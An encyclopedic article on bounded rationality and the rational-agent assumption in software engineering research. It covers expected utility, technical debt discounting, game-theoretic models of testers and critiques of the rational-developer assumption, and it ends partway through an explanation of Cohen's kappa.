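# Bounded rationality in software engineering: the rational-developer assumption, its critics, and what behavioural economics offers instead

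## What it means to call a developer rational

Bounded rationality is the view that people choose sensibly within the limits of their knowledge, time and ability to calculate. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon developed it as an alternative to the rational agent of economic theory, who has consistent preferences and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Much research on software development treats developers as rational agents in this economic sense. Critics of that assumption draw on Simon, on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and on field studies of experienced people at work. Whether the critics are right depends partly on the meaning of "rational", which is narrower in economics than in everyday speech.

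A developer has to write a module and can use one of two tools. The first always saves 2 hours. The second saves 5 hours half of the time and nothing the other half. Kina, Tsunoda and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Decision Criteria of Software Developers Based on Prospect Theory*, gave open source developers this choice in a questionnaire. The expected value of a tool is the average saving, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The second tool has the higher expected value, at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 hours against 2 hours for the first.

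An hour is not always worth the same, though. If the module is due tonight, the first two hours saved may get the developer home for dinner, while the next three only add some slack. A simple model values a saving at the square root of the hours, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. Expected utility is the average of these values, weighted by probability. It is √2, about 1.41, for the first tool and 0.5 × √5, about 1.12, for the second. A developer with these preferences should take the sure saving, even if it shrank to an hour and a half. Economists call this risk aversion, and it involves no error of reasoning.

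Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that the richer a person is, the less each additional ducat is worth to them. His example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Buying the ticket for 9,000 ducats makes sense for a rich man but not for a pauper, although its expected value is 10,000 ducats for both.

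A rational developer can prefer a gamble to a sure thing. If the developer will miss the deadline without saving at least 4 hours, and nothing else matters, the sure tool is useless and the gamble, which has an even chance of success, is the rational choice. Both developers prefer more hours to fewer, but they differ in how much each extra hour matters. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring this by finding the gamble that a person considers exactly as good as the sure thing. For the square-root developer, a sure 2 hours is exactly as good as a 63% chance of saving 5, so 2 hours has a value of 0.63 on a scale from 0 for no saving to 1 for 5 hours.

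Writers on software sometimes confuse expected value with expected utility. Torkar, Furia and colleagues (2018), in *Arguing Practical Significance in Empirical Software Engineering*, describe a manager choosing between two approaches to code review. One yields 940 dollars for certain, and the other yields 1,000 dollars with 95% probability and otherwise nothing. They give the second approach an "expected utility" of 950 dollars, which is its expected value. With a square-root utility function, the sure option has an expected utility of 30.7 and the gamble 30.0, so a manager who takes the 940 dollars may well be maximising expected utility. Torkar and colleagues rightly call this choice risk averse. They use it to introduce a version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's descriptive theory of risky choice, but the example fits expected utility theory just as well.

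A common argument for averaging is that it gives better results in the long run. Over a hundred modules, the sure tool saves 200 hours. If the risky tool succeeds or fails independently on each module, it will save about 250 hours, with only about a 2% chance of saving fewer than 200, and even the square-root developer should switch to it if what counts is the total. But a tool that fails on one module may fail on all of them because it does not suit the codebase. The square-root developer then has an even chance of saving 500 hours or nothing, and the sure tool is again the better choice. Many decisions also happen only once, such as the choice of a programming language for a product that will last ten years.

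### The conditions on a rational agent

The stronger argument for expected utility is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944. If a person's preferences meet four conditions, then there is some utility function whose average is higher for whichever option the person prefers. Economists usually add two more conditions, one on beliefs and one on time.

Completeness means that a person can rank any two options or call them equally good. This is easy with two libraries that do the same job, but much harder when the choice is between spending a month making a product usable for blind people and spending it closing security holes. A developer with no settled view on that choice does not seem irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many philosophers hold that rationality governs only the judgements a person actually has. Most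 decision theorists then require only that the gaps in a person's rankings could be filled without breaking the other conditions.

Transitivity means that a developer who likes framework B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. The usual defence is the "money pump". Imagine a developer who accepts the first two comparisons but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, this developer is willing to move to B, then to C, and then to give up a free weekend to return to A, ending up with the original framework and one less free weekend. Such cycles could arise if the developer compares A with B on speed, B with C on documentation and C with A on the licence. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with that. John Broome replies that the worth of a fully described option cannot depend on which options it is compared with. A team that ranks frameworks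 by a single total score avoids these cycles.

Independence means that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. If there is a 30% chance that the customer cancels a feature whichever test library the developer picks, the size of the cancellation fee should not affect the choice of library.

This is the condition that people most famously break, though it sounds harmless. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the test in the early 1950s. In one version, a hundred numbered tickets decide the prize. People first choose between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble with 33 tickets for 2,500 dollars, 66 for 2,400 and one for nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between 34 tickets for 2,400 dollars and 33 tickets for 2,500, with nothing on the remaining tickets, and many now take the larger prize. No utility function fits both choices,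 because the first implies that 0.34 times the utility of 2,400 dollars is more than 0.33 times the utility of 2,500 plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing, and the second implies the reverse. Many people who understand this still stand by their choices, since risking a certain 2,400 dollars feels different from choosing between two gambles that could both leave them with nothing. Decision theorists still disagree about whether these people are making a mistake.

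The fourth condition in the theorem, continuity, means roughly that however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be worth taking. Developers who say they would never risk losing customer data still deploy code, which carries a small chance of losing it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. Developers seldom have them, and the statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this in 1954 by deriving a person's probabilities from the person's choices. If a developer would rather stake a prize on a bug in the payment code than on one in the login code, the developer thinks the first more likely. As evidence comes in, a rational agent revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

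P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

Torkar and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to the rate at which a test fails across many builds, but a single failure is enough to illustrate it. Suppose that one commit in ten breaks a module, and that the test catches 90% of real breakages but also fails 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. Out of 1,000 commits, 90 fail because of a real fault and 45 fail without one, so the probability of a real fault after a failure is 90/135, or two in three. A rational developer would therefore raise their estimate of a fault from one in ten to two in three, rather than treat the failure as proof or dismiss it as a flaky test.

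The last condition is that a developer discounts the future at a constant rate. Temporal discounting means valuing an outcome less the later it comes, and the standard economic model assumes that a rational agent's rate does not change with the delay. *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* (2019) describes a typical software case, in which a developer decides whether to spend days now on a reusable library that will save days later. A constant rate keeps plans stable. Someone who prefers 4 days saved now to 5 saved next month should also prefer 4 days saved in a year to 5 saved in a year and a month, because the gap is the same. A developer who prefers the 4 days in the first case but the 5 in the second will plan to wait, then change the plan a year later without having learned anything new. In *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering* (2019), a replication with software professionals,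 the median discount rate fell as the horizon lengthened, so the condition does not describe them well.

These conditions apply to a developer's choices, not to the thinking behind them. Participants in *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* chose "as if" they were using discount rates, and the study leaves open how they reached their choices. Likewise, a developer who has never multiplied a probability by a utility can still be a rational agent if their choices are consistent. The conditions also allow for generosity. A developer who gives up a Saturday to fix a stranger's bug may want the stranger's program to work.

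### Four meanings of the word

Writers on software use "rational" in at least four senses but seldom distinguish them, and the division into four is this reference's own. The sense described so far is the one economists use, maximising expected utility.

Others mean that a developer follows an orderly process. In the classic text, *A Rational Design Process* (1986), the software engineers David Parnas and Paul Clements defined a perfectly rational person as one who "always has a good reason for what he does". They set out a sequence of documents, from the requirements through the division into modules and their interfaces to the code, but were sure that no project had ever gone this way. Clients do not know exactly what they want, and facts that come up during implementation undo earlier decisions. They also list reusing software from another project, which saves money but may not give the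 designers what they would have built from the requirements alone. This departs from their ideal process, yet an agent who maximises expected utility would often do it.

"Rational" can also mean "unemotional". Ralph (2013), in *The Two Paradigms of Software Design*, contrasts a Rational Paradigm, whose designers are "procedurally rational", with an alternative in which they are "emotional and creative". Expected utility theory does not oppose emotion to rationality in this way. A developer who dreads the old billing code and gives up a small bonus to avoid it has a preference like any other. Emotion would count against rationality in the economists' sense only if it made choices inconsistent, for example if an angry developer reversed that morning's preference in the afternoon without any new information.

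Finally, some critics call a field rationalistic because research in it focuses more on technical matters than on people. Lenberg, Feldt and Wallgren (2015) observe that most software engineering research has dealt with technology and process, and that work on organisational, social or psychological factors was rare. This is a claim about what researchers study. A field can focus on technology without assuming anything about how developers choose, and a researcher can study motivation with a model of perfectly rational agents.

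The different meanings of "rational" are easily confused. *Towards a Theory of Affect and Software Developers' Performance* (Graziotin, 2016), a dissertation on developers' moods and emotions, moves within one paragraph from the assumption that agents are rational to a "rationality-above-everything paradigm" and then to the neglect of human-related topics. Each complaint may be fair, but each needs its own evidence. For example, counting papers about compilers does not show whether the researchers who wrote them think that developers maximise expected utility.

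### Normative, descriptive and prescriptive theories

Even in the economists' sense, "developers are rational" can be part of three kinds of theory. A normative theory is about how an ideal agent would choose, a descriptive theory is about how people do choose, and a prescriptive theory is about what advice would help them choose better. For the developer with the two tools, the normative answer follows from the probabilities and the developer's own utilities, while the descriptive answer comes from watching what developers pick. The prescriptive answer might be to try the risky tool on ten small modules first and write down the hours.

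Calling a developer rational can be a description, a standard or a piece of advice, and different evidence bears on each. If most developers choose in ways that no utility function fits, expected utility fails as a description of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that does not settle whether people should choose by expected utility, which depends on arguments such as the money pump or Allais's example. Advice is judged by whether people who follow it do better. Parnas and Clements give an example of advice built on an ideal that nobody reaches. They recommend following the rational process as closely as possible, then writing the documents as if the project had followed it exactly, because later readers need a clear account of the design more than a history of its wrong turns. Economists have also used expected utility just to predict choices, in which case it may be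 wrong about the thinking behind them.

### How economics came to rely on rational agents

Economists defined the rational agent by its motives and abilities before they defined it by conditions on its preferences. *Bounded sociality* (Frerichs, 2019) traces the figure back to Adam Smith, whose economic man was self-interested but also had particular talents and a willingness to trade and invest. John Stuart Mill deliberately narrowed this picture to the pursuit of wealth, and William Stanley Jevons turned economic man into a calculator of pleasure and pain so that he could treat him mathematically. In the early twentieth century economists added full information and perfect foresight, again for the sake of the mathematics. By the middle of the century they had dropped most of the psychology and required only that choices be consistent, a requirement that von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage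 made precise. Frerichs warns that many critics mistake this construction for a description of real people. The mistake is somewhat understandable, since working economists often put self-interest and perfect knowledge back into their models.

Simon objected that no real person could do the calculations, and from the 1950s he proposed bounded rationality in their place. It included what he called satisficing, the idea that people search only until they find something good enough. In the 1970s, Kahneman and Tversky instead kept the rational agent as a yardstick and measured how people's judgements and choices departed from it. The critique in their *Prospect Theory* (1979) begins by stating the rule of expected utility. Frerichs sees a lasting split between the two approaches, with Simon's at odds with mainstream economics and Kahneman and Tversky's drawing closer to it. Both are now called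 behavioural economics. Lenberg, Feldt and Wallgren borrowed that name in *Towards a Behavioral Software Engineering* (2014), where they proposed "behavioural software engineering" for research on the behavioural and social side of software engineers' work.

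## Rational agents in software engineering research

Software engineering researchers seldom write that developers are rational agents. They usually adopt the assumption when they borrow a method from economics or operations research, such as a cost-benefit calculation, a scoring table or a game-theoretic model. Some of these methods are used only to recommend how people should choose. Others are used to predict what developers will do, and the predictions can fail if developers do not choose rationally.

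### Boehm's software economics

The American software engineer Barry Boehm brought economic analysis into the field with his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Its best-known part is COCOMO, a model that predicts the effort a project will take from the size of the program. For a small team on a familiar kind of problem, the basic version gives

effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

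In Boehm's effort model, which he fitted to 63 past projects, a program of 10,000 lines takes about 27 person-months and one of 100,000 lines about 302. The model does not include a decision maker, so it makes no assumption about rationality.

The rational-agent model becomes relevant when a manager uses such figures to choose. Boehm's book also teaches present values and statistical decision theory, including how to calculate what information is worth. Suppose that a company can build its own search engine, which will earn 200,000 dollars if it works and lose 40,000 if it does not, or license one and earn 60,000 for certain. If success and failure are equally likely, building has the higher expected value, at 80,000 dollars. With a prototype that reliably showed whether the engine would work, the company could build in the good case and license in the bad one, for an average of 130,000.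 It should therefore pay up to 50,000 dollars for the prototype. This can be good advice even if no manager reasons this way unaided. But it requires the manager to supply the probabilities and care only about the average. A company that could not survive a loss of 40,000 dollars would have good reason to license.

From about 2003 Boehm promoted value-based software engineering. He complained that most methods treated every requirement, test and defect as equally important, and he wanted engineers to weigh each by its value to the project's stakeholders. The simplest way to do this is to convert everything into money. Wagner defends this approach in *Using Economics as Basis for Modelling and Evaluating Software Quality*, arguing that money is the only unit to which all the influences on quality can be reduced. He concedes that inflation, exchange rates and differing wages make the figures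 hard to compare. He also notes that some employees may prefer that nobody knows what their decisions cost, because this helps to hide mistakes. Such employees may be rational, but their interests differ from the company's.

Boehm's own theory, set out with Apurva Jain in 2005, relies less on a single total. A project needs the support of its customers, users and developers, who want different things from it. Boehm and Jain used utility theory to work out what each party values, but the goal was for the parties to negotiate a plan that each would count as a win. This negotiation is the part of the theory closest to Simon. A customer who would like delivery in six months but will accept any plan within nine is satisficing. The analysis around the negotiation still uses the economists' tools and needs the same estimates.

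### Scoring options against weighted criteria

Many software methods for choosing between designs, components or requirements come from a branch of operations research that deals with several criteria at once, as Fagerholm, De los Ríos and colleagues, in *It's About Time*, point out. The team gives each criterion a weight, scores every option on every criterion, and adds up the weighted scores. Here a team compares three frameworks, with scores out of ten:

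| Framework | Speed (weight 0.5) | Documentation (weight 0.3) | Licence (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6.4 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6.3 |

The total for B is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.4, so the team picks B. Using a single total rules out preference cycles, but the choice depends heavily on the weights. If the team gives speed and documentation 0.4 each, C wins by 6.6 to 6.0.

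Adding up scores lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low one on another. That is reasonable for speed and documentation. But if option C's licence forbids commercial use, good documentation can't make it acceptable to a company, so the team has to rule it out before scoring.

One way to set the weights is the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s and in which people compare the criteria two at a time. Someone who thinks speed is twice as important as documentation, and documentation twice as important as the licence, should think speed is four times as important as the licence, which gives weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A person who answers "three times" to the last comparison is slightly inconsistent. The procedure measures this inconsistency, and users are supposed to revise their answers when it gets too large. Saaty evidently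 did not expect people to start with consistent preferences, so his method is better seen as a way of building them.

Fagerholm and colleagues instead criticise these methods for narrowing "decision" to mean picking one option from a given set. A developer who dislikes both proposed designs and thinks of a third has also made a decision, as has one who commits to a design without comparing it with any other. The table is useful only after someone has found the three frameworks and decided to choose among them.

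### Technical debt as a loan

In 1992, Ward Cunningham compared shortcuts in software development to debt. The team borrows time, and the interest is the extra work that later changes require. This comparison makes the methods of finance seem applicable. *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* reports that prescriptive models of technical debt often discount future savings at a fixed financial interest rate.

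Suppose that cleaning up a module takes 10 days now and saves 3 days a year for the next four years. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the savings are worth 3/1.05 + 3/1.05² + 3/1.05³ + 3/1.05⁴ = 10.6 days today, so the team should clean up the module. At 10% they are worth 9.5 days, so the team should leave it alone.

A bank loan's contract fixes the interest, but technical debt takes extra time only when developers work on the code, and nobody knows how often they will. If there is a 30% chance that the company will drop the module after two years, the savings at 5% fall to 9.1 days, and the clean-up is no longer worthwhile. A rational agent can account for this risk, but only with a probability that most teams would have to guess.

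*A systematic literature review on Technical Debt prioritization* (Lenarduzzi, Besker and Taibi, 2021) examined 44 studies of how to rank debts for repayment and found that the proposed measures cover only a small part of what practitioners consider. A developer who ignores the computed ranking may therefore know something the measures leave out.

### Judging defect predictors by average accuracy

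A defect predictor flags modules likely to contain bugs, usually from code measurements and records of past bugs. Researchers commonly compare predictors by accuracy, the share of modules they classify correctly, averaged over several projects. Here the rationality assumption is about the person who will use the predictor.

If a program has 1,000 modules and 100 are defective, a predictor that never flags anything is 90% accurate. Another predictor flags 250 modules, including 80 of the defective ones. It classifies those 80 and 730 sound modules correctly, so it is 81% accurate. If checking a flagged module takes 1 hour and each missed defect adds 20 hours of work later, the team spends 100 × 20 = 2,000 hours with the first predictor. With the second, it spends 250 hours on checking and 20 × 20 = 400 hours on missed defects, a total of 650. At one hour per check, the second predictor saves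 time whenever a missed defect adds more than about three hours of work. Accuracy favours the first predictor because it gives false alarms and missed defects the same weight.

Averaging over projects has a similar problem. A predictor that saves 20 hours on each of nine projects and wastes 100 on the tenth saves 8 hours on average, more than one that saves 7 hours every time. A manager with a single project may sensibly prefer the predictor that always saves 7. Judging quality by its costs and benefits, as Wagner demands of researchers, would deal with the false alarms, but an average cost would still hide the loss on the tenth project.

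### Games between developers

Game theory deals with choices whose outcome depends on what other people choose, and it usually assumes that everyone involved is rational. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

Testers who want their bugs fixed soon can exaggerate the priority of their reports. Gavidia-Calderon, Sarro and colleagues (2020) studied this "priority inflation" in *The Assessor's Dilemma*. About a quarter of the engineers in their survey said it was frequent on their projects, and another 64% said it was occasional.

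A simplified example shows why it happens. Two testers each report one serious bug and one minor bug. The programmers have time to fix two of the four, and they start with those labelled urgent, choosing at random if there are too many. An honest tester labels only the serious bug urgent, while a dishonest one labels both urgent. Each tester's payoff is the number of their own bugs that they can expect the programmers to fix:

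| | Colleague is honest | Colleague inflates |
|---|---|---|
| Tester is honest | 1 | 0.67 |
| Tester inflates | 1.33 | 1 |

A tester who inflates while the colleague is honest has two of the three urgent bugs, each with a two in three chance of being fixed, and so can expect 1.33 fixes. Inflating is better whatever the colleague does, so the only equilibrium is for both to inflate. Each then gets one bug fixed on average, the same as if both were honest. Users are worse off, because the programmers can now expect to fix only one of the two serious bugs.

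The inflation depends on what the testers want as well as on their rationality. If they value a serious bug more than three minor ones, honesty is the better strategy whatever the colleague does.

A real project has many reporters with many possible strategies, so the payoff table is too large to solve directly. Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues took strategies from 42,620 issues in the records of Apache, a large family of open source projects. They simulated the repair process to calculate the payoffs and looked for equilibria among those strategies. In the usual process, where reporters set the priorities, everyone was dishonest at equilibrium. This remained true even when a separate team checked the priority labels and caught 90% of the false ones.

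They proposed a different process, "assessor-throttling", in which the programmer who fixes a bug gives it a priority afterwards. If the reporter's label differs, the reporter loses reputation, and reports from people with a poor reputation are more likely to wait. In simulation, a penalty of 20% made honesty by everyone the only equilibrium, and the process resolved 97% of high-priority tasks, 69% better than relying on reporters' labels. The survey suggests that real reporters are more honest than the simulated ones, since only a quarter of respondents called inflation frequent, while in the equilibrium without the penalty everyone inflates priorities all the time. The process may therefore solve a smaller problem than the model suggests.

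The same group, Gavidia-Calderon, Sarro and colleagues, applied the method to developers who prefer quick, careless code to careful code. *Game-theoretic Analysis of Development Practices* proposes a single reviewer who catches only 25% of the careless work. If a shortcut saves 2 hours, that chance of detection deters a rational developer as long as the rework takes more than 8 hours. The group also surveyed game theory in software engineering and found highly idealised models that rarely used data from real projects.

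A lack of data can make a model useless in practice. The management scholar Robert Austin modelled two developers who compete for promotion and sometimes get impossible deadlines. Each can ask for more time and look weak, or cut corners and say nothing. The blogger Derek Jones summarises the model in Shape of Code's *A prisoner's dilemma when agreeing to a management schedule* (2019). Asking for time carries a penalty C, cutting corners alone a penalty Q₁, and cutting corners when the colleague does the same a penalty Q₂, where Q₁ < Q₂ < C. Both developers asking for time is an equilibrium if the probability of an impossible deadline is at least 1 − Q₁/C, which is 60% when C = 10 and Q₁ = 4.

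Frequent impossible deadlines therefore make it easier for developers to be honest and ask for more time, probably because a developer who asks stands out less if the colleague is likely to be asking too. A manager who sets fewer impossible deadlines, but punishes requests for time as much as before, could get more bad code on the deadlines that remain impossible. Jones nevertheless thinks the analysis has no practical use, because nobody can reasonably estimate the penalties or the probability.

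### Why people write software for free

Open source looks like a problem for the economists' view, since people give away time they could sell. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole wrote that this behaviour is "initially startling" to an economist. Their paper *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* explains much of it with "career concerns", the idea that people work hard now to show future employers how good they are.

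Their programmer weighs both immediate and later costs and benefits. The immediate cost is the time spent, and the immediate benefits include a program that works better for the programmer's own purposes. The later benefits are job offers and the respect of other programmers. Suppose that fixing a bug takes 6 hours that the programmer could sell for 40 dollars each, and that the programmer would pay 100 dollars to be rid of the bug. The fix then has an immediate net cost of 140 dollars, but it is still worth making if it raises the programmer's expected later earnings by more than that.

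This account makes testable predictions. Programmers should contribute more where the right people can see who did the work, and contributors with a good reputation should earn more. Il-Horn Hann and colleagues (2004) followed contributors to three Apache projects from 1998 to 2002 and found that a higher rank in the Apache community was associated with wages 13% to 27% higher. This fits the theory, although programming skill could explain both the higher rank and the higher wages.

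Lerner and Tirole (2004), in *The Economics of Technology Sharing*, were pleased at how much of open source existing economics could explain. The risk is that a model can accommodate any contribution if it can add a new taste for each new observation. Someone who contributes anonymously, with no career to advance, can still count as rational if the model includes a taste for helping. Such an explanation has content only where it also predicts when people will not contribute, as the career-concerns explanation does.

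### The rational design process

Research on software process uses "rational" to mean following an orderly procedure. Parnas and Clements compared the ideal process to a published proof, in which theorems follow from axioms. One reason they gave why no project can work that way is that even designers with all the facts could not keep so much detail in mind and would make mistakes. This is very close to Simon's argument.

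They recommended the ideal anyway, partly because designers can use it to decide what to do next and managers can measure progress against it. The "faking" in their title refers to the tidied-up documents, which they defended by pointing out that mathematicians also publish polished proofs without showing how they found them. The documents should still record which alternatives the designers rejected and why, so that later maintainers do not try them again. Such documents are poor evidence of how developers make decisions, because they make a team look more rational than it was.

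In *The Dangerous Dogmas of Software Engineering*, Ralph and Oates (2018) object to the ideal itself. They define a dogma as a belief that people hold regardless of the evidence, and one of their examples is that developers design software to satisfy requirements. A requirement is something a system must have to succeed. If a system could succeed with either passwords or fingerprints, neither is a requirement. The people involved may also disagree about what success means, or ask for things that would harm them. In one study, users asked for two virtual learning environments to run at once, although having several was the main problem with the existing system. The belief does damage when a contract is based on it. A contractor who realises that the specified system is not what the client needs must either deliver it anyway, build something better and risk a penalty, or use up time and goodwill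 renegotiating.

This argument is a stronger objection to the orderly process than to the economists' agent. Someone who maximises expected utility does not need requirements in the strict sense, and can value a feature because it makes success more likely or cheaper.

Ralph and Oates also criticize the division of work into analysis, design, coding and testing, which they call "Royce's Ontology" after Winston Royce, the engineer associated with the step-by-step "waterfall" model. Most people now accept that these activities do not happen strictly in order, but Ralph and Oates argue that the categories themselves are bad. Studies show that designers work out the problem and the solution together, with each changing the other. Testing includes designing and coding the tests, and when a test fails, the fault may lie in the test. If we know only that a developer is testing, we cannot tell whether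 they are working with a user or a debugger. Ralph and Oates also argue that researchers wrongly believe developers follow methods effectively.

Parnas and Clements would have agreed with much of this as a description. They differ from Ralph and Oates on whether an ideal known to be false helps people or misleads them, and neither paper tests this. Ralph and Oates cite many studies of how designers work, but they infer that the ideal does harm, as when they write that overconfidence in requirements "likely interferes" with creativity. They show that a curriculum guideline, a guide to the field's body of knowledge, a development method and a Wikipedia sidebar use much the same categories as the waterfall model. It is harder to show that the people who wrote these would keep those categories whatever the evidence.

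### How widespread the assumption is

Becker, Walker and McCord (2017), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Intertemporal Choice in Software Engineering*, examined how common the assumption of rationality is in research on decisions with consequences at different times. They first searched for papers containing both "intertemporal choice", the economists' term for such decisions, and "software engineering", and found none. A broader search for "time", "decision making" and "software engineering" in three databases returned 889 results. Removing duplicates and irrelevant papers left 155, of which 93 had some empirical component and 88 discussed trade-offs. Only 13 used empirical methods to study the trade-off decisions themselves.

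They concluded that rational choice is the standard model in these papers, and so dominant that researchers usually don't mention it. In this model, decision makers weigh clearly defined options against stated criteria, and the papers treat the act of choosing as straightforward. In one study of technical debt, for example, decision makers would apparently make the optimal choice if they had perfect information. The work of Carmen Zannier and Frank Maurer is an exception. They interviewed software designers and found that the designers compared options when solving a well-defined problem, but mostly did not when they were still working out what the problem was.

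The conclusion about rational choice is less well supported than the counts. Becker and colleagues read only the 13 empirical papers closely, and they do not say how many of these assume that developers choose rationally. They had to infer the assumption because, they say, papers rarely state it, and they add that the papers often fit bounded rationality. Some of the 13 do not discuss how people choose. A paper that offers a scoring method without discussing choice may assume that developers are rational, or it may be about something else.

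Becker, Chitchyan and colleagues (2018), in *Trade-off Decisions Across Time in Technical Debt Management*, did the same for technical debt, with a firmer result. Of 240 papers that involved trade-off decisions, 37% proposed a solution and 27% evaluated one, but only nine (under 4%) studied actual decisions about debt in software projects. Even papers about the decision process rarely examined how people decide. Most attention went to measurements that would feed into an idealised process.

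A count like this shows what researchers have neglected, but not what they believe about developers. A researcher can devise a formula for repaying debt while knowing that nobody follows it. Treating the formula as a description of developers is a mistake that Becker calls the normative fallacy. The count also can't show whether developers decide badly, and the nine studies of real decisions provided little evidence on that question.

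A more recent review, *Creating an Encouraging Context* (2025), is about companies rather than decision makers. Its premise is that technical debt builds up unintentionally where a company's culture and processes do not support managing it, and that encouragement, dedicated time and proper processes can reduce it. A better formula for weighing costs and benefits would not have prevented this debt, because nobody knew they were taking it on.

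## The charge that the field puts rationality above everything

Researchers seldom study how developers decide, and some critics conclude that the field has a false picture of people. Graziotin makes the most sweeping version of this charge in his 2016 dissertation on affect (moods and emotions), where he writes that software engineering research is "too confined in the fallacy of the rationality-above-everything paradigm". He also cites Kahneman's view that it is unrealistic to understand human behaviour only through rational models.

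Graziotin credits the point about rationality to *Do Developers Feel Emotions?* (2014), in which Alessandro Murgia and colleagues looked for emotions in developers' comments on bug reports. Their introduction makes the milder claim that a rational view gives only a partial picture. Graziotin's sentence goes well beyond this in alleging a fallacy, since a partial picture can be accurate as far as it goes.

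Ralph had made a similar charge in 2013 about research on software design. He argued that what he called the "Rational Paradigm" dominates this research, and that writing about it may suggest that serious professionals follow it while amateurs do something else. He admitted that his empiricist leanings may have biased the analysis. One of his examples is a 2004 paper on design research that cites Herbert Simon 13 times and treats design as a search for solutions to problems. Simon was also a leading critic of the economists' rational agent, so Ralph's charge is not about that agent.

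Graziotin does not set out his argument step by step, but it seems to need these steps:

1. Software engineering research assumes that developers are rational agents.
2. People are not rational agents.
3. Developers are no exception.
4. A theory built on a false assumption misleads the people who use it.
5. Researchers should therefore give up the assumption.

The argument works only if "rational" means the same thing throughout. If it means "unemotional", people are obviously not rational, but it is hard to find a researcher who assumes they are. If it means maximising expected utility, some researchers do assume it, but evidence that developers have emotions does little to refute them.

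### Neglecting people and assuming that they are rational

The main figures on the neglect of human topics come from Lenberg, Feldt and Wallgren (2015), in *Behavioral Software Engineering*. In June 2014 they searched the Web of Science, a database of academic papers, for work on software engineering or software development. About 70% of the papers also listed a technical topic, and less than 5% listed a human one. The human share had grown from around 2% in 1993 to over 7% in 2013.

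Lenberg and colleagues call these figures very coarse, and their search terms favour the technical side. The six technical terms are everyday words in the field, such as "design", "testing" and "programming". The four human terms are "human factors", "personality" and words that begin with "social" or "psychol". A paper that listed "programming", "emotions" and "motivation" would have counted only as technical.

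They then did a more careful review, screening more than 10,000 titles and abstracts for 55 concepts, mostly from organisational psychology. This left 250 papers from 1997 to 2013, including 39 on communication and 31 on personality. Eleven concepts had no papers. Only 13 papers reported an experiment, and only ten had authors from both software engineering and the social sciences. The total of 250 is too low, because they did not search again for concepts that a recent review had covered, such as motivation. They concluded that the area was "neither new nor un-researched", but that the work was concentrated on a few concepts.

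The field did neglect people, although less than the 5% figure suggests. But neglecting people is different from assuming they are rational, and papers that do study people may also assume this. Lenberg and colleagues classed 40 of their 250 papers under the economics of software engineering, where models of rational agents are most common.

Lenberg and colleagues compare software engineering with economics before behavioural economics became widely accepted, but they do not say that software engineers assume rational developers. The similarity they describe is that both fields recognised the importance of psychology early, then mostly ignored it and later took it up again.

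According to Lenberg and colleagues' 2014 workshop paper, the early behavioural economists took a model that economists often used, looked for cases where people did not behave as it predicted, and used those cases to build a better model. This method requires a model that makes definite predictions. Expected utility theory does, so Allais could test it with two questions about lottery tickets. In software engineering, the closest counterparts are specific models, such as a constant interest rate for technical debt or a game between testers who report bugs. But a paper on a faster way to generate tests has no model of choice to refute.

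Lenberg and colleagues wanted behavioural software engineering to be a research area of its own. In 2015 they broadened their definition of a year earlier to include cognitive aspects, such as how people judge and decide, and studies of engineers that are not tied to any particular activity. They wanted a name and a definition partly for what they call political reasons, to use in arguments with funding agencies and more technical colleagues. Their case for a separate area needs only the claims that people matter to software projects and that researchers have studied them too little, so it does not depend on the claim that the field assumes rational agents.

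A narrower version of the charge is easier to defend. According to *Beware the Normative Fallacy* (2020), many studies of software engineering commit the normative fallacy by treating a standard for how people should make decisions as a description of how they make them. The criticism concerns research on decisions, which is a small part of the field.

### Emotions and consistent choices

The evidence that people do not perfectly maximise expected utility is strong, but it comes from experiments on choice such as Allais's. The evidence Graziotin adds is mostly about feelings.

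Graziotin cites the information systems scholar Claudio Ciborra, who argued that affect makes things matter to us, for better or worse. If Ciborra is right, a developer without feelings would have no utilities to maximise, because no outcome would matter more than another. Moods could still make a developer's choices inconsistent. To measure how often this happens, a researcher would have to offer the same people the same choice when they are in different moods.

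In the closest study that Graziotin reviews, Colomo-Palacios and colleagues (2013) interviewed thirty experienced managers about the hardest decisions in software projects and the emotions involved. Negative emotions prevailed. The managers mostly felt resignation, frustration and annoyance when they ranked projects, and anxiety was the most common emotion when they chose a development strategy. The researchers recommended training managers to keep such emotions from influencing their decisions much. But the interviews did not test whether the feelings changed what the managers chose. A manager who cancels a colleague's project may feel resigned and still be making the right decision.

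### What raters found in Apache's bug reports

Murgia and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could detect emotions in developers' writing. They reasoned that it could not if human readers disagreed about which emotions the writing expressed. Their raters judged 792 comments from the Apache projects' issue tracker. In the main part of the study, 16 computer science students and researchers, divided into two groups, labelled 392 comments with emotions from a standard list.

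The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance. This matters when an emotion is rare. Suppose that two raters each find anger in 5 comments out of 100, and that only one comment is on both lists. They agree on that comment and on the 91 that neither of them marked, which is 92% of the total. But two raters who each marked 5 comments at random would agree on about 90.5%. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

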